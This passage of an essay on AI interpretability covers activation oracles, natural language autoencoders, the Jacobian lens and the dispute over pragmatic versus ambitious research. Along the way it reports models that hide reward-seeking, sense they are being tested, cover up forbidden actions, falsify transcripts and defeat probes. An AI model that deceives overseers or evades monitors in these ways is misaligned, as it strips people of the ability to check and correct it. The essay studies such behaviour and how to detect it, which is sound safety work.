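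*Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds faults in the standard training data. It recommends giving vectors from several layers and tokens to the oracle at once, and training on text that the studied model wrote.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained their own oracles and became cautious about them. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, its confident answer was an invented explanation about a memorable brand name. The minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse, but a question always gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around.

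### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder does without the question. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it compresses an activation vector into a short text instead of a few numbers. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns the vector into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into a vector:

1. Researchers run the studied model on some text and save a vector, *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
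2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the studied model, receives *h* in place of a token and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's layers up to that point, reads only the description and predicts the vector, *ĥ*.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, |*h* − *ĥ*|², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error.

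At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received such a vector as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text from the point of view of a model predicting the next word, and fine-tuned both halves of the autoencoder on the summaries. After this fine-tuning, the autoencoder explained 30–40% of the variation in the vectors. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

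A low reconstruction error doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The two halves could end up using a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried the information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them on. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

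Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked whether the descriptions were related to Claude's behaviour. They returned to the poem about the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and edited the description at the end of the first line to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude along the difference between the two vectors. This worked about half the time, and the poem then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

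Steering along "mouse" might simply make Claude more likely to say "mouse", whatever the description meant. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered along the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not promote any particular number. This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude used, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in Anthropic's public interface.

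The results were most useful when nobody knew what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where Claude answered in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Claude seemed to keep treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

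### Invented details

The descriptions are fluent, but many of their details are false. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. False claims were usually related to the text, and claims about its general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued.

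Researchers can use the reconstructor to partly check a description's claims. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true, and Anthropic's researchers rely on this in practice. The rule is sensible, but neighbouring tokens can have similar activations, so the same mistake could also recur.

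Both checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it, but a claim that Claude "suspects a trick" can't be verified that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a suspicion that the activation doesn't contain, much as the oracle could infer that the user is a doctor. A linear probe has far less capacity to make that kind of error.

### Whether Claude suspects a test

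Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this for one belief, Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. Because they could not observe the suspicion, they changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower it. For each transcript, they generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test.

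Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions counted as aware of a test, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of transcripts counted as aware was above 5% in ten of 16 real evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. Making the prompts more realistic lowered this share or left it unchanged. As expected, steering Claude towards the idea of a test raised the share, and steering it away lowered it.

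These results support using the readings to compare one evaluation with another. The percentages mean little on their own, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by accident, 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens sampled from each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and 39% with 500.

In one evaluation, which tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude more often wrote that it suspected a test than the descriptions showed this suspicion. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But they missed the suspicion even at tokens right next to the words in which Claude expressed it.

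### What a reading leaves out

Tom McGrath of Goodfire has pointed out that something may be there even if a tool doesn't show it. The autoencoders are an example. Anthropic's researchers gave an AI agent the model from the earlier auditing game. This model had learned to please automated scoring systems. When the agent could use an autoencoder and talk to the model, it could find the root cause without any training data, which it could not do reliably with earlier tools. That autoencoder read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Others, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, revealed some of the model's odd preferences but never the scoring systems behind them. An auditor using only the later layer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

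A model may also contain information that it can't describe in its output. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect the trigger in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their method would find a fault like that.

Readings are also incomplete because describing every token takes so much text. A 1,000-token answer requires about 500,000 tokens of description, and the researchers consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents often produce much longer ones, so somebody has to choose which parts to read.

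### The Jacobian lens

Another tool takes less compute and produces a list of single words. Its forerunner, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and feeds it directly into the weights that normally turn the final vector into token scores. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. If someone asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" might appear in a middle layer before the model outputs "eight".

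The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for directions that change. For each layer *l*, researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*, and then calculate

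scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *h* is the vector to be read, norm is the model's usual rescaling, *W* holds the output weights, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

A two-dimensional example without the rescaling and softmax shows the effect. Suppose the output direction is (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "spider", and the later layers on average swap a vector's two numbers. If the middle layer's vector is (3, 1), the logit lens gives "Paris" 3 and "spider" 1. The Jacobian lens first swaps the numbers to get (1, 3), so it correctly ranks "spider" first.

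On any one prompt, a direction might lead to a word only because of something peculiar to that prompt. Averaging keeps the directions that tend to make the model output "spider" across prompts, whether immediately or later.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude counted to five, for example, "halfway" and "done" appeared. When the researchers suppressed the part of the residual stream that the lens reads, Claude still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" in some safety tests. When the researchers removed "fake" and "fictional", Claude sometimes misbehaved in ways it otherwise had not.

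Another experiment used the lens to explain a new kind of training. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Suppressing those representations removed most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the words are connected to behaviour. The experiment also means that training on what a model would say can change what the lens shows. Developers who use both therefore need to watch for the problem Amodei described, in which a reading improves but the behaviour doesn't.

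The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* advises readers to expect false positives. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and more data and further tuning did not help. Both models are much smaller than Claude and may organise their reasoning differently, but the result is still a good reason to test the lens on each new kind of model before relying on it.

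An improved version, the J++ lens, reduces the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values to the average. They cluster the activations at each layer, calculate a separate table for each cluster, and combine the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

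### Why two teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to working on whatever seemed most likely to help make advanced AI safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team changed course because AI's rapid progress had created new problems and opportunities, and because the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

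The team changed its approach partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and lowered the reconstruction error, but could not say what a lower error meant if it was still above zero. It now wants each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable problem chosen so that success would count as progress towards the real goal. One example is stopping a model from noticing that it is in a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that ambitious work might succeed with enough time and doesn't call for an end to it. Nanda has been blunter elsewhere and, according to Wiblin, considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

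Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully towards research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text was proving tractable.

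Lindsey also describes a new need for interpretability. Developers now watch for misbehaviour largely by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models can also falsify the written record. According to Henry, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

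Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That judgement bears on the goal Amodei set in 2025, for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. There has been real progress. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. But showing that a tool detects most problems requires a detection rate, and Anthropic's public safety roadmap doesn't include one. In the same update, the company retired the roadmap's only alignment goal, to keep Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, while it considers which goals would be more effective. With a month left before 2027, the tool doesn't meet Amodei's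 target, since its own developers would not use it as a primary defence.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, answered the pessimists in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and often exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this fuller view matters most when different explanations fit the same behaviour, as with a model that may be scheming. He also hopes that deep understanding will carry over to future models better than tricks that happen to work on current ones.

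One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected payoff at all. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Both are probably right about the history of science, but that doesn't settle how a safety team should spend the next 18 months.

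Gao's more concrete argument rests on a different kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers then removed every part that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

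One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that tells single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. People can follow every step, and the model fails at this task if they remove the few connections involved.

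This is much closer to an explanation than a paragraph from a verbalizer. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. The models are also tiny, and closing quotation marks is much simpler than deceiving an auditor. The researchers began to build "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one, which might eventually let people use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one.

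### The case against looking for small parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions. If a few simple mechanisms could produce intelligence, they suggest, programmers might have written them down decades ago. Meteorologists predict storms without following molecules, and psychologists learned a great deal about people without tracing neurons. A model may take up a terabyte, so there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp.

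Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that feature visualisation, studies of neurons in BERT, the Chinchilla circuits work and sparse autoencoders each raised hopes and then ran into serious trouble, despite years of work by talented people. They would rather work from the top down, by finding directions in a model's activations that represent broad properties such as honesty and using them to monitor and control the model. When Google DeepMind's team changed course, Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's reverence for its leading figures.

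These failures justify criticism of claims that full understanding was close. They are weaker evidence that it is impossible, because most of them came from methods less than ten years old. The comparison with weather also leaves out that forecasters earn trust by making a prediction every day and finding out the next day whether it was right. When a tool indicates that a model suspects a trick without saying so, researchers may never find out whether that reading was right.

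### Checking a reading without a map

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that partial readings are sometimes useful and that nobody has a complete map, but they disagree about whether people can trust the readings without one.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when a verbalizer describes a model's activation in words, nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the sentence may be made up. The essay also warns that if interpretability tools must always beat methods that only read a model's output, the work that survives will be the work that wins this comparison, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

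Researchers can best use partial readings as leads, checking each one with another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a test where Claude had to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. The word "deception" also appeared in the readings, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

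The investigation was good, and it relied on a tool from the ambitious programme to confirm the reading. But nobody can compute and study a graph for every alert from a monitor that covers millions of conversations, and a second method doesn't help with cases the first never flags. A model might also learn to avoid detection. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe ended up detecting none of the cases it should have, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

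Researchers could follow Jonas and Kording's advice to test a method first on a system that people already understand. For example, they could check whether an oracle's account of a weight-sparse transformer matches its known circuit. They would need to train the oracle from a separate, larger model, because a network that has learned little more than how to complete Python code can't write a description of itself.
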